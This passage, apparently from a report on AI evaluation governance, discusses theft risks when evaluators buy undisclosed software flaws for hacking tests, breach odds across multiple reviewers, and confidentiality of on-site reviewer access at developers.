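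Testers can also become targets for theft because of what they buy. Axios reports that EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked to build a harder hacking test from software flaws that nobody had made public. Anyone who stole the finished test would have a set of undisclosed flaws to exploit. EquiStamp's chief executive said that each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

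Each additional reviewer adds another place records can leak from. If five organisations each had a 3% chance of a breach during a review, the chance of at least one breach would be about 14%. This is a good reason to send most reviewers only the packets they need and let one or two investigators see the rest.

Reviewers who work in the developer's offices don't need to copy the records. OpenAI's assessors use a secure on-site environment, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work there. But a developer who runs the reviewers' computers could see which files they open and guess what they suspect. An agreement could forbid this monitoring and have a third party keep the access logs sealed unless someone suspects a leak.
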